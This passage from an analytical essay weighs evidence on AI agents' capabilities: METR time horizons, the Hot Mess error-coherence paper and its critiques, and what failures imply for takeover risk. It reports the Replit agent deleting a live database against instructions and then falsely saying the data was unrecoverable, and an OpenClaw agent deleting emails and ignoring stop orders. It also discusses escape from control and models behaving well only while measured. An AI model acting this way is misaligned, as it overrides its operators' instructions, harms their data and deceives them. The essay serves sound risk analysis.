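METR's tasks are also easier than running a shop in some important ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Claudius had to deal with lying customers, and Luna had a budget that ran down every day. An AI trying to escape human control would face all three difficulties at once, because its opponents would be intelligent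 and one mistake could expose it. METR's scores therefore probably overstate how well current agents would do at escaping.

The best data for the sceptic come from inside AI companies. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear or impossible requests. These figures are lower than METR's partly because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. But he puts the gap between OpenAI's real tasks and projections from METR's scale at 33 times, so expertise can't explain all of it.

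METR has since tried to test the missing skills. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on how far models can speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

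In late 2026 the sceptic therefore has a reasonable case that AI agents could not yet escape human control and stay free. The case is weaker for attacks that an agent can repeat, because even an unreliable agent can be a dangerous hacker if it can keep trying. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts. It can fail at a break-in many times with little consequence before it succeeds, but if people discover its plan to escape, it may never get a second chance.

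### How quickly the evidence expires

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America gives a figure of four months. These rates produce very different growth over a year:

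| Doubling time | Growth in the horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| Seven months | About 3 times |
| Four months | 8 times |
| 89 days | About 17 times |

The four-month figure fits the change since Claudius opened its shop. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is an almost ninefold increase in about 13 months.

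The latest values are very uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people as long as 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. METR's staff had already called the measurement extremely noisy.

Two outside analysts have checked the method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending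 the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth probably looks more impressive than it was.

Agents have also improved quickly on real research tasks at OpenAI. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. An agent's failure on such a task in March was therefore a poor guide to whether agents would fail at it in October.

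The pace of improvement may be increasing. After examining internal data at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't properly check the estimate.

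Better record-keeping can fix forgotten purchases within weeks, but poor judgement seems to last longer. Mona's food counter was still nearly empty after a change of model, and METR's tests in November found a similar weakness. A 2025 story about a forgetful agent is therefore mostly out of date, while a story about a current model's bad judgement may still be accurate a year later, though someone would have to repeat the trial to know.

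### When incompetence is the danger

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. He wrote on X that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

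To do this, the agent needed only permission to alter the database and a bad decision, not a plan or a hidden goal. Its false statement was almost as dangerous as the deletion, because Lemkin would have lost the data for good if he had believed it.

A case from February 2026 is closer to loss of control. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running in OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent had behaved well with a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she reported that the agent lost her instruction when it condensed its history to save space. It began deleting emails and kept going when she used her phone to tell it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to stop it.

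The story spread partly because of Yue's job, and the agent damaged only an inbox. But it acted against its operator's wishes and ignored her orders to stop. People fear both behaviors from a far more capable system. The agent apparently behaved this way because it forgot something, much as Luna forgot its attendance policy. Brief episodes like this don't require long-horizon coherence, and a lack of it can cause them.

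For accidents, the likelihood ratio therefore favors danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents fail a simple task 60% of the time if they are prone to serious accidents and 30% of the time if they are not. One random failure then raises the probability that they are prone to serious accidents from 20% to 33%. A reader who learns that an agent ruined a shop can reasonably become less worried about a takeover and more worried about accidents.

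### Random errors and consistent ones

Hägele and colleagues, most of them linked to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, asked whether the failures of capable AI would look more like accidents or more like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance. If a model answers the same question 30 times, it has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if it gives many different answers. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. This ratio runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is random.

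Incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6. Its total error is 10 and its incoherence is 60%. If a better model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, the total error falls to 5 but the incoherence rises to 80%. The better model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, their errors became more incoherent. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, though the attempts had similar accuracy.

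In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were somewhat less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

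From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about training a model towards a badly chosen goal, because a model can pursue such a goal consistently.

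RobertM strongly criticizes the prediction in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. He describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the Hot Mess paper's measure, this model is extremely incoherent, yet it hardly ever goes wrong, so its incoherence is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. He also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

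In reply, members of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They defended the link with task length as extremely robust. They also argued that if a model deceived people to reach a goal of its own, the deception would show up as bias. RobertM answered that such a model could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a model would gain little by waiting in any of the paper's tests.

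*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one, so the spread of answers might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that the measure lumps together faults with different causes and fixes.

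The vending simulations fit the paper only partly. The early breakdowns look like variance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI in one run and made a good profit in others. Opus 4.7 behaved much more consistently, refusing all of its hundreds of refund requests. This may not count as an error by the agent, because its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money. That makes it an example of the badly chosen goals that Hägele and colleagues still worry about.

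Even if the prediction is right, it offers little comfort about total harm, because it means only that one kind of disaster is less likely relative to another. Tech Policy Press' *The blind spot in AI safety* warns that the claim is about to enter governance debates and needs closer scrutiny. A regulator who took it as general reassurance would be misreading it, since an accidental meltdown at a plant is as dangerous as one an AI causes on purpose.

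People can also dismiss one danger and take another seriously. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the idea of superintelligence but calls the OpenAI experiments behind the Hugging Face attack reckless. A comic failure says something different about each kind of risk:

| Risk | What a comic failure says about it | What would be better evidence |
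|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Some reason for more concern, especially if the agent ignored an instruction or had access it did not need | Counts of blunders across all uses of an agent, with the damage each one did |
| Misuse | Almost nothing, because a criminal can supply the judgement that the agent lacks | Tests of hacking and other harmful skills with the safeguards off |
| Loss of control over today's agents | Mild reassurance about capability, if the trial was typical and the model was current and well equipped; little about propensity | Repeated trials lasting weeks, in which skilled people try to deceive the agent |
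| Loss of control over later agents | Very little, and less with each new model | The trend in such trials from one model to the next |
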